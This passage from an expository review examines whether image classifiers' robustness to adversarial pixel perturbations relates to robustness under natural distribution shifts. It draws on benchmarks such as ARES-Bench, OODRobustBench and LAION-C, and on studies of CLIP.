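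Besides the background, ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, which alter the appearance of the object itself. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out that many ObjectNet scenes are cluttered and contain several objects, so a network may name the wrong one. The ObjectNet result is consistent with greater reliance on context, but the experiments with pasted backgrounds are stronger evidence.

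### A misleading cue can protect against attacks

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether giving a network a spurious cue makes it harder to attack. They tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising every value in one colour channel by a quarter of the full range. Most pictures from the first five classes got a red tint, most from the other five got a green one, and the rest got the opposite tint. In the strongest version, 95% of pictures had the usual tint for their class. They trained ResNet-18s in the standard way and attacked them on test pictures tinted in the same proportions.

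Accuracy was higher when the tint was more reliable, both with and without an attack, but it improved by up to four times as much under attack. Brightening or darkening the pictures instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

The size of the cue explains this well. The tint changes a colour channel by about 64 levels, while an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can change that channel by only eight. The tint can't separate a cat from a bird, since both belong to the first five classes, but it can help rule out the other five.

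Moayeri and colleagues tested real backgrounds by retraining their networks separately on the Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand versions of ImageNet-9, then attacking each network on the kind of images it was trained on. Informative backgrounds, as in Mixed-Same, raised accuracy under attack in every case, usually by more than they raised clean accuracy.

This protection lasts only as long as the correlation does. If test pictures got their tints at random, a network that relied on the tint would make more mistakes even without an attack. The experiment shows that a spurious feature can be robust to small perturbations, which is consistent with the evidence from Ilyas and colleagues that networks also use fragile patterns.

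### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

The linear theory does not explain all the results for ℓ∞ training. Using a wider version of ResNet-50, Moayeri and colleagues found that some ℓ∞-trained networks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the network with standard training did. The theory can't explain this decrease because it predicts that standard training already gives spurious features zero weight. It also assumes unlimited training data and completely separate core and spurious features, but a spurious feature can be part of the object itself, such as its colour.

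Wang and colleagues analyse a classification task in which the standard classifier does use the spurious feature. Each picture has a core attribute that always matches the label and a spurious attribute that matches it with probability ζ, the strength of the bias. The classifier doesn't observe these attributes directly. It receives a noisy feature for each one, drawn from one of two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. How easily it can tell the two clouds apart is the feature's separability,

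$$m=\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu ,$$

which is the squared distance from the midpoint to either centre, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose each feature is a single number with variance 1, with μ = 1 for the core feature and μ = 2 for the spurious one. Their separabilities are then 1 and 4. With ζ = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the core feature is right 84 per cent of the time. One that uses only the spurious feature is right 93 per cent of the time on the training distribution, but only half the time on balanced data, where the spurious attribute is unrelated to the label. The best classifier for the training distribution uses both features.

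Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step. Wang and colleagues simplify it to two stages. They find the best linear classifier for clean data, perturb the training data once to attack that classifier, and find the best classifier for the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on balanced, unattacked data.

The table shows the results of this procedure for three invented cases, each with one number per feature, a variance of 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The weights shown are for the spurious feature relative to the core feature.

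| Strength of bias ζ | μ, core feature | μ, spurious feature | Spurious weight, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.21, 0.18 | 83.1, 83.4 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.35, 0.33 | 96.4, 96.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.89, 1.26 | 63.0, 57.9 |

The attack moves both features by 0.1 towards the wrong label, so the less informative feature loses a larger share of its value. In the first case, the spurious feature often disagrees with the label, so its average push towards the correct label is only 0.4. The attack reduces this by a quarter, to 0.3, while the core feature loses a tenth. In the last case, the spurious feature's average push falls by only 6 per cent, from 1.8 to 1.7. This is a smaller share than the core feature loses, so the new classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

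Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with smaller perturbations. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations improved balanced accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the bias was moderate. When the bias was strong, it helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. ℓ2 perturbations generally did not help. In the first case above, training against an ℓ2 attack of comparable size raises the spurious weight from 0.21 to 0.23, because the attack mostly perturbs the core feature, which has the larger weight.

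In these invented cases the gains are tiny and the loss is large, so the exceptions may matter less in practice than the rule. Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions with linear classifiers, including ones attacked at every training step, but only on synthetic data with two features. They note that separability is hard to measure in real images, so their analysis remains a possible but unconfirmed explanation for the mixed ℓ∞ results on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds.

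### What this means for a shared cause

The background experiments are hard to reconcile with the claim that the same features cause both failures, since a network can become harder to attack by relying more on the background. The expectation that progress on one problem should bring progress on the other also fails in these experiments, most clearly for ℓ2 training. The results don't affect the geometric argument about random noise, which implies nothing about a change of background.

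Whether attacks and natural shifts have a common cause depends partly on what the attacker may change. Xiao and colleagues let an attacker choose the background instead of altering pixels slightly. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, they found at least one background that made a standard network answer with the background's class. Such an attack exploits the same weakness as an accidental change of scene, but uses the worst case among many backgrounds. Gilmer and Hendrycks describe adversarial examples in general in much the same way.

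The remedy also has to match the kind of change the network will face. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on images of objects with random backgrounds and another on the original photographs. The first was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the second on images with random backgrounds, but less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful clue.

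## Across many models, does one kind of robustness predict the other?

Comparing two networks can show that a training method improved resistance to attacks but reduced accuracy in fog. To learn whether the two kinds of robustness usually go together, researchers run the same tests on dozens or hundreds of networks. The results help answer two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether networks that resist attacks are also more accurate on shifted pictures that nobody has attacked. The other is whether networks that resist attacks on clear photographs also resist attacks on shifted ones, such as foggy photographs.

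To test whether a network still resists attacks after a distribution shift, researchers attack the shifted pictures. Robust accuracy under the shift is defined as before, except that the pictures come from the shifted distribution Q. It can't exceed the network's ordinary accuracy on Q, because an attacker can leave alone any picture the network already misclassifies.

### One architecture, trained in different ways

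*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called ARES-Bench and tests 55 ImageNet models on it. The models had standard training, pretraining on a larger dataset, or adversarial training, mostly with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The seven shifted test sets include ImageNet-Sketch (50,000 black-and-white sketches), Stylized-ImageNet (photographs repainted by style transfer), and ImageNet-V (objects shown from viewpoints that a program chose to mislead classifiers).

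Their main conclusion is that, for a given architecture, robustness to attacks trades off against robustness to natural shifts. The table shows this for ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and includes an ordinary ResNet-101 for comparison. The pretrained version was first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes.

| Accuracy (%) | ConvNeXt-B, standard | ConvNeXt-B, adversarial | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | ResNet-101, standard |
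|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 83.8 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| ObjectNet | 26.3 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 19.1 |
| ImageNet-V | 19.9 | 11.5 | 24.5 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.6 | 12.2 | 54.6 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet-C (100 − mCE) | 53.2 | 38.8 | 59.6 | 29.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.3 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.2 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 26.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 21.5 | 23.6 | 25.1 | 9.1 |

Adversarial training gave ConvNeXt-B 56.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. It lowered the network's accuracy on four of the shifted test sets but raised it on the three that change an object's style. Liu and colleagues list style transfer among the shifts that adversarially trained networks handle badly, but their results mostly contradict this. Of the fourteen networks they tested with and without adversarial training, eleven were more accurate on Stylized-ImageNet with it and three were slightly less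 accurate. Kireev and colleagues had found no gain on ImageNet-R, though they used a smaller, 100-class version of ImageNet.

Adversarial training also lowered ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy by nearly seven points, which probably explains part of the losses elsewhere. The ResNet-101 has almost the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, but does worse on five of the seven shifted sets and better only on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V. This comparison is rough because the two networks differ in design as well as training, but it suggests that lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the losses on new viewpoints and surroundings. That would fit the evidence that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds.

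Plain vision transformers (ViTs) were an exception to the trade-off. For ViT-B, adversarial training raised average accuracy on the seven shifted sets from 19.9 to 25.2 per cent. Most of this gain came from sets with changes of style, such as ImageNet-R, where accuracy rose from 32.8 to 50.7 per cent. Accuracy on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V still fell slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial images act as extra training data for ViT, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network.

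The trade-off also disappears when one compares adversarially trained networks with each other. A ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 34.1 per cent and averaged 15.7 per cent on the shifted sets, while Swin-L, a large transformer, had 62.3 and 31.0 per cent. Swin-L also had higher clean accuracy, at 78.7 per cent against 66.1, so the better architecture seems to have improved all three. The correlation is therefore positive across architectures, even though adversarial training usually has a negative effect within one. It does not show that making a given model harder to attack will help it with natural shifts.

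### The disagreement over CIFAR-10

The same caution applies to a positive correlation that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found on CIFAR-10. They took networks from RobustBench, their public leaderboard that ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack, and measured the networks' ordinary accuracy on corrupted pictures, on CIFAR-10.1, and on CINIC-10, whose pictures come from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on all three. They note that gains in robust accuracy often came with gains in clean accuracy, which could produce the correlation by itself.

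Compared with standard training, methods that protect against ℓ∞ attacks made networks worse at flagging pictures from unfamiliar datasets, such as house numbers and textures. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks were about as good at this as standard ones.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later tested 706 models and found no evident correlation on CIFAR-10 between robust accuracy on the original test images and ordinary accuracy on shifted ones. They attribute this to different models trading accuracy for robustness at different rates. The correlation therefore depends heavily on which models are compared, as five of their CIFAR-10 networks illustrate. Robust accuracy here is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the shifted columns average over natural shifts and corruptions.

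| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy on shifted pictures (%) | Robust accuracy on shifted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBF, a cheap form of adversarial training | 83.3 | 43.3 | 64.9 | 25.3 |
| TRADES, a common adversarial method | 84.9 | 52.6 | 66.5 | 31.6 |
| BDM, the most robust on the original pictures | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 44.4 |
| PLAT, designed for corruptions | 94.7 | 0.1 | 80.3 | 0.0 |
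| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 |

In the top three rows, accuracy on shifted pictures rises with robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues found. Adding the other two rows reverses the relationship. CARD-Deck and PLAT, which were leading methods on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions, have the highest accuracy on shifted pictures in the table but almost no resistance to attacks. A network can therefore handle many natural changes well even though an attacker can fool it on nearly every picture.

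### Attacking pictures that have already shifted

Li and colleagues designed OODRobustBench mainly to test whether resistance to attacks persists when the data shifts. Of their 706 models, 187 came from published work and they trained the rest themselves, mostly with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They attacked each model on 19 kinds of shifted data, fifteen with standard corruptions and four with natural shifts. The natural shifts differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the benchmark has 23 kinds. Including the tests of unfamiliar attacks, this took about 60,700 evaluations. AutoAttack would have been too slow, so they used an attack that gives similar results in about a thirtieth of the time.

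Under distribution shift, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Some shifts caused much larger drops. The ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 lost an average of 30 points on foggy images, 32 on low-contrast images, and 38 on renditions such as drawings.

Part of this loss occurs because the networks misclassify more shifted pictures even before any attack. BDM classified 93.2 per cent of the original pictures correctly, and 76 per cent of those withstood the attack, giving a robust accuracy of 70.7 per cent. On shifted pictures, it classified 76.0 per cent correctly, but only 58 per cent of those withstood the attack, giving a robust accuracy of 44.4 per cent. If the share withstanding the attack had stayed at 76 per cent, robust accuracy under the shift would have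 been about 58 per cent, so ordinary mistakes account for roughly half of the 26-point loss. The other half comes from pictures that the network still classifies correctly but that an attack can now make it misclassify. The shift seems to have brought the decision boundary closer to those pictures.

Models that start out more robust also lose more robust accuracy under dataset shifts. BDM lost 26 points and FBF lost 18. BDM's extra training still helped, since its robust accuracy remained much higher than FBF's, but its lead shrank.

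### A straight line and where it leads

For most of the dataset shifts, one can predict a model's robust accuracy on the shifted pictures from its robust accuracy on the original ones. The relationship is close to a straight line:

$$\text{robust accuracy under shift}\approx a\times\text{original robust accuracy}+b .$$

For most shifts, the line accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation between models. Ordinary accuracy also follows a line, as Recht and colleagues had found for standard networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training makes ordinary accuracy on corrupted images easier to predict from accuracy on clean ones. For Gaussian noise, clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation in accuracy on noisy images among standard networks, but about 80 per cent among adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues suggest that corruption harms standard networks by very different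 amounts, and that adversarial training makes networks more alike by limiting the damage.

The line can also be used to estimate how robust current methods could become under the shift if developers perfected them on the original pictures. Setting the original robust accuracy to 100 per cent gives an estimate of 100a + b. FBF and BDM are a rough example. Between them, original robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points and shifted robust accuracy by 19.1, so a is about 0.70 and b about −4.9. The estimate is then 65 per cent, close to the 66 per cent that Li and colleagues get from all their CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ training. They get 71 per cent for CIFAR-10 models with ℓ2 training and only 43 per cent for ImageNet models. In ImageNet fog the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on clear pictures brings only about one point on foggy ones.

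The figures presented as upper limits are extrapolations. BDM, the most robust model on the paper's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, scores 70.7 per cent, so there are no data for the last 29 points of the line. The line also fits poorly for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and the CIFAR-10 renditions, and the models that depart from it are mostly the best ones. The forecasts are more convincing as evidence that current methods transfer badly than as limits on what any method could achieve.

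Robustness to one attack is also a poor predictor of robustness to some others. Li and colleagues tested models on six attacks they had not been trained against. Two were ordinary perturbations with a larger budget or a different norm, and robustness to these correlated with robustness to the training attack. The other four were not limited by a norm: one changed a picture's colours, one bent its shapes slightly, and two kept the change small according to a model of human perception. For ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10, robustness to the training attack had almost no correlation with robustness to bent shapes or to one of the perceptual attacks. It did correlate with robustness to colour changes, perhaps because these more closely resemble ordinary pixel perturbations. If protection against one small change doesn't always extend to another, it is less surprising that it often fails to extend to a new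 background.

### Training choices that depart from the line

A model above the line keeps more of its robustness than its original score predicts. Li and colleagues measure a model's distance from the line the way Taori and colleagues measure effective robustness, but they use robust accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy.

More training data moved models above the line, and synthetic images worked about as well as real ones, except against unfamiliar attacks, where real images helped more. Newer architectures also helped, with ViT furthest above the line. Larger models did better than predicted on shifted data but worse than predicted against unfamiliar attacks, because the robustness they gained was mostly against the attack used in training. Most of the advanced data augmentation methods raised robust accuracy under shifts, but by less than the line predicts.

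Variation regularisation (VR), a method designed for unfamiliar attacks, also helped slightly on shifted data. A ResNet-18 trained with VR had a robust accuracy of 31.4 per cent on shifted pictures, compared with 30.2 per cent for ordinary adversarial training. But its clean accuracy was more than ten points lower, at 72.9 per cent, so the small gain isn't worth it for most uses.

The departures were larger for unfamiliar attacks. A method called HE had a robust accuracy of 53.8 per cent on the original pictures, which ranked it seventieth, but it ranked third once Li and colleagues counted shifted data and unfamiliar attacks. HE averaged 46.2 per cent against the six unfamiliar attacks, compared with 35.8 per cent for BDM. These scores depend on a fixed set of attacks with fixed settings, and a stronger attack might lower them.

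HAT, another adversarial training method, fell from 22nd place to 57th. Its robust accuracy dropped by 46 points when the test images contained Gaussian noise, compared with 9 points for the average model. A defence that works well on clean images can therefore lose much of its robustness when an attacker starts from noisy ones, even though random noise is the shift with the best-established geometric link to adversarial attacks.

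Combining methods for the two problems has not worked well so far. Li and colleagues tested a network that had been trained against several attacks at once. The training used a technique for handling distribution shifts and treated each attack as a separate source of data. The network's robust accuracy on shifted images was 26.2 per cent, four percentage points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that the technique might work better if it treated groups of images, rather than attacks, as the sources.

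### What pretraining changes

Adversarial training is designed to defend against attacks, but it also affects accuracy under natural shifts. Large-scale pretraining allows a test in the opposite direction, because it often improves accuracy under natural shifts without any training against attacks. If the same improvements reduce both kinds of failure, pretrained models should also be harder to attack.

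In ARES-Bench, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on every shifted set. ViT-L's average accuracy across the seven sets rose from 19.8 to 46.2 per cent. The same pretraining made ViT models more resistant to attack but Swin models less resistant. Pretraining without labels also had mixed effects. Masked image modelling greatly improved accuracy under natural shifts but made ViT models easier to attack, especially with larger budgets. A contrastive method made a ResNet-50 harder to attack but barely changed its average accuracy on the natural test sets.

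Pretraining did not reliably improve robust accuracy after adversarial training either. Swin-B reached 57.3 per cent robust accuracy from random starting weights and 57.4 per cent after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, though the pretrained model got there sooner. Starting ViT-B from CLIP's image encoder lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7 to 42.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the encoder depends on the text it was trained with, and that adversarial training therefore had to rebuild much of it.

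### CLIP under shifts and under attack

CLIP is the best-known case of a large improvement under natural shifts. It has one network for pictures and one for text, both trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet, which researchers call zero-shot classification. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot classification with CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75 per cent.

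*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) measured adversarial vulnerability and out-of-distribution failure in the same CLIP models. The table compares two of these models with standard networks of the same architecture. The attacks perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/16, standard | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
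|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 62.7 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1 | 60.5 | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 48.5 |
| ObjectNet | 35.8 | 39.8 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| One-step attack | 8.3 | 5.9 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Repeated small steps | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The CLIP version of ResNet-50 is 16 points less accurate than the standard version on ImageNet but 25 points more accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so its effective robustness is very high. The advantage is smaller for ViT-B/16, where CLIP is clearly ahead only on renditions and sketches. The standard ViT-B/16 probably had extra pretraining too, since its clean accuracy is close to the 84.6 per cent of the pretrained ViT-B in ARES-Bench and far above the 75.8 per cent of the one trained only on ImageNet. *ConvNet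 vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) similarly found that supervised models did better than CLIP on most robustness tests except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and suggests this is because the supervised models had trained on exactly the classes in the tests.

CLIP was no more robust to attacks than the standard networks. Both have close to zero accuracy at 8/255, so the smallest perturbation that causes an error is a more sensitive measure. The median was 0.004 of the full range for the standard ViT-B/16, or about one of the 256 colour levels, and 0.001 for the CLIP version, or about a quarter of a level. CLIP's decision boundary was therefore closer to a typical picture, even though CLIP was more accurate on drawings.

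The result was different when the attacks were made for another network. Adversarial examples that one method created to fool a ResNet-152 left the standard ResNet-50 with 47.9 per cent accuracy and the CLIP version with 52.3 per cent, although CLIP's accuracy was 16 points lower before the attack. This fits the idea that attacks transfer between networks that learn similar features. CLIP learned from different data, so it may share fewer of its fragile features with a network trained on ImageNet. An attacker with access to CLIP can still find and exploit the fragile features it does have.

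CLIP can also be misled by text in a picture, which hardly affects ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class several times on each ImageNet picture. The standard ResNet-50 still classified 68.7 per cent of the pictures correctly, but the CLIP version classified only 22.6 per cent correctly and gave the printed class for 40.4 per cent. CLIP had learned from the web that text in a picture often describes the picture. This cue is usually helpful, but someone can exploit it by putting a handwritten label on an object.

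These results show that progress against one failure doesn't always bring progress against the other, but the two could still share a cause. CLIP may still rely on faint patterns that attackers can reverse, but these patterns may hold up in drawings and sketches as well as in photographs. The geometric argument is about random noise, so it gives no reason to expect a gain on drawings. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was less accurate than standard networks on corrupted pictures, where one might expect the two kinds of robustness to be more closely linked.

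### The data or the captions?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet network in its data, its training objective and the way it chooses a class, so a comparison between the two can't show which difference matters. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) isolates the effect of the data by comparing CLIP models trained on different datasets. Models trained on varied pictures from the web were robust to natural shifts, including those trained on two collections of only about 12 and 15 million pictures. CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs had no effective robustness, just like supervised ImageNet networks, so captions alone don't provide it. Fine-tuning the web-trained models on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness but didn't remove it.

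*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also attributes CLIP's distributional robustness to its training data. It notes that CLIP's accuracy falls by 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, about half the drop of most ImageNet models.

The data could help in two ways. Varied data may teach a network features that work in many settings, such as the shape of a dog in photographs, cartoons and sculptures. Or the data may include pictures very similar to the test pictures. Training on Instagram pictures raised the same doubt about ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues tested for this overlap by removing test pictures that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a collection that supplied part of CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized-ImageNet. They conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's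 success under natural shifts. But pictures that resemble the training data may also be easier, so removing them could lower accuracy even if CLIP had not memorised examples.

### Hardened versions of CLIP

Developers have trained CLIP against attacks, so standard and adversarial training can be compared on web-trained models too. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including six "robust CLIP" models fine-tuned on attacked pictures. These six did worse than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A, where their accuracy averaged 34.2 per cent, and on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, where it averaged 31.6 per cent. SigLIP2, a newer model similar to CLIP, did best overall without adversarial training.

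This agrees with the results for the ImageNet networks in ARES-Bench, where adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A for nearly every architecture. The averages cover different numbers and sizes of models, though, so they don't isolate the effect of hardening as cleanly as comparing each model with its own original would. Jia and colleagues also did not measure accuracy under small perturbations, so their results show how much hardening can reduce accuracy under natural shifts but not how hard SigLIP2 is to attack.

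Their third test used pictures that an image generator made from unusual descriptions, such as two green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. A search program selected descriptions whose pictures fooled a classifier, much as the ImageNet-A filter selected photographs that fooled one. Ordinary CLIP classified only 38.3 per cent of these pictures correctly, although there were only ten animal classes. CLIP's varied training data did not cover every odd combination of familiar things.

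### New distortions for models trained on the web

The overlap problem affects corruptions too. Blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only show that a model has trained on similar pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) identifies examples of every category of ImageNet-C corruption in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, and cites evidence that test sets based on changes of style also overlap with it.

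They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another turns it into bent vertical lines. The other four cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, shift horizontal strips of it as in a damaged video, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Their test set, LAION-C, has more than 130,000 pictures in 16 broad classes, with five strengths of each distortion.

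To check that LAION-C was less familiar than ImageNet-C, Li and colleagues compared the features that a CLIP model extracted from each dataset. By a standard measure of distance between two sets of pictures, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C about 40. The larger distance doesn't rule out similar images in LAION, which presumably includes collages and damaged pictures.

The study tested 58 models and ran 11,400 laboratory trials with 19 people. In each trial, a person saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose its class. The best model and the best person were about equally accurate on mosaics, bent lines and shifted strips, though people did better than every model on the most severe bent lines. On stickers, shapes and checkerboards, the best model was far more accurate than the best person.

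Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten networks on such tests. Exposure to the distortions in training is less likely to explain these results than those on ImageNet-C, so the best models do seem to have become better at handling unfamiliar pictures. However, people might have done better with more time, and most of the models were still less accurate than people on the mosaics and shifted strips. Li and colleagues also didn't run adversarial attacks on the models in their main experiments. A model could be highly accurate on these distortions and still misclassify a very slightly altered version of every picture, as CLIP's results on drawings had already shown.

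The models also make different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where c_obs is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share one would expect by chance given their accuracies. If a person and a model are each right 80 per cent of the time, chance alone gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the observed share is 0.80, κ is 0.375. The values for people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to those for older networks. The gain in accuracy has therefore not made the models' mistakes more human. Li and colleagues think that the models combine many cues, probably including the background, but they did not test which ones.

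They also fine-tuned one large CLIP-based model on pictures with the same six distortions, to check that these pictures still contained enough information to be classified. Its accuracy rose from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent with stickers and from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent with bent lines, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed above 99 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that it used cues that people would not. Training on a distortion can thus nearly eliminate the failures that the distortion causes without giving the model more human-like features. A model trained on billions of web pictures could have achieved a good score on an older test such as ImageNet-C in the same way.
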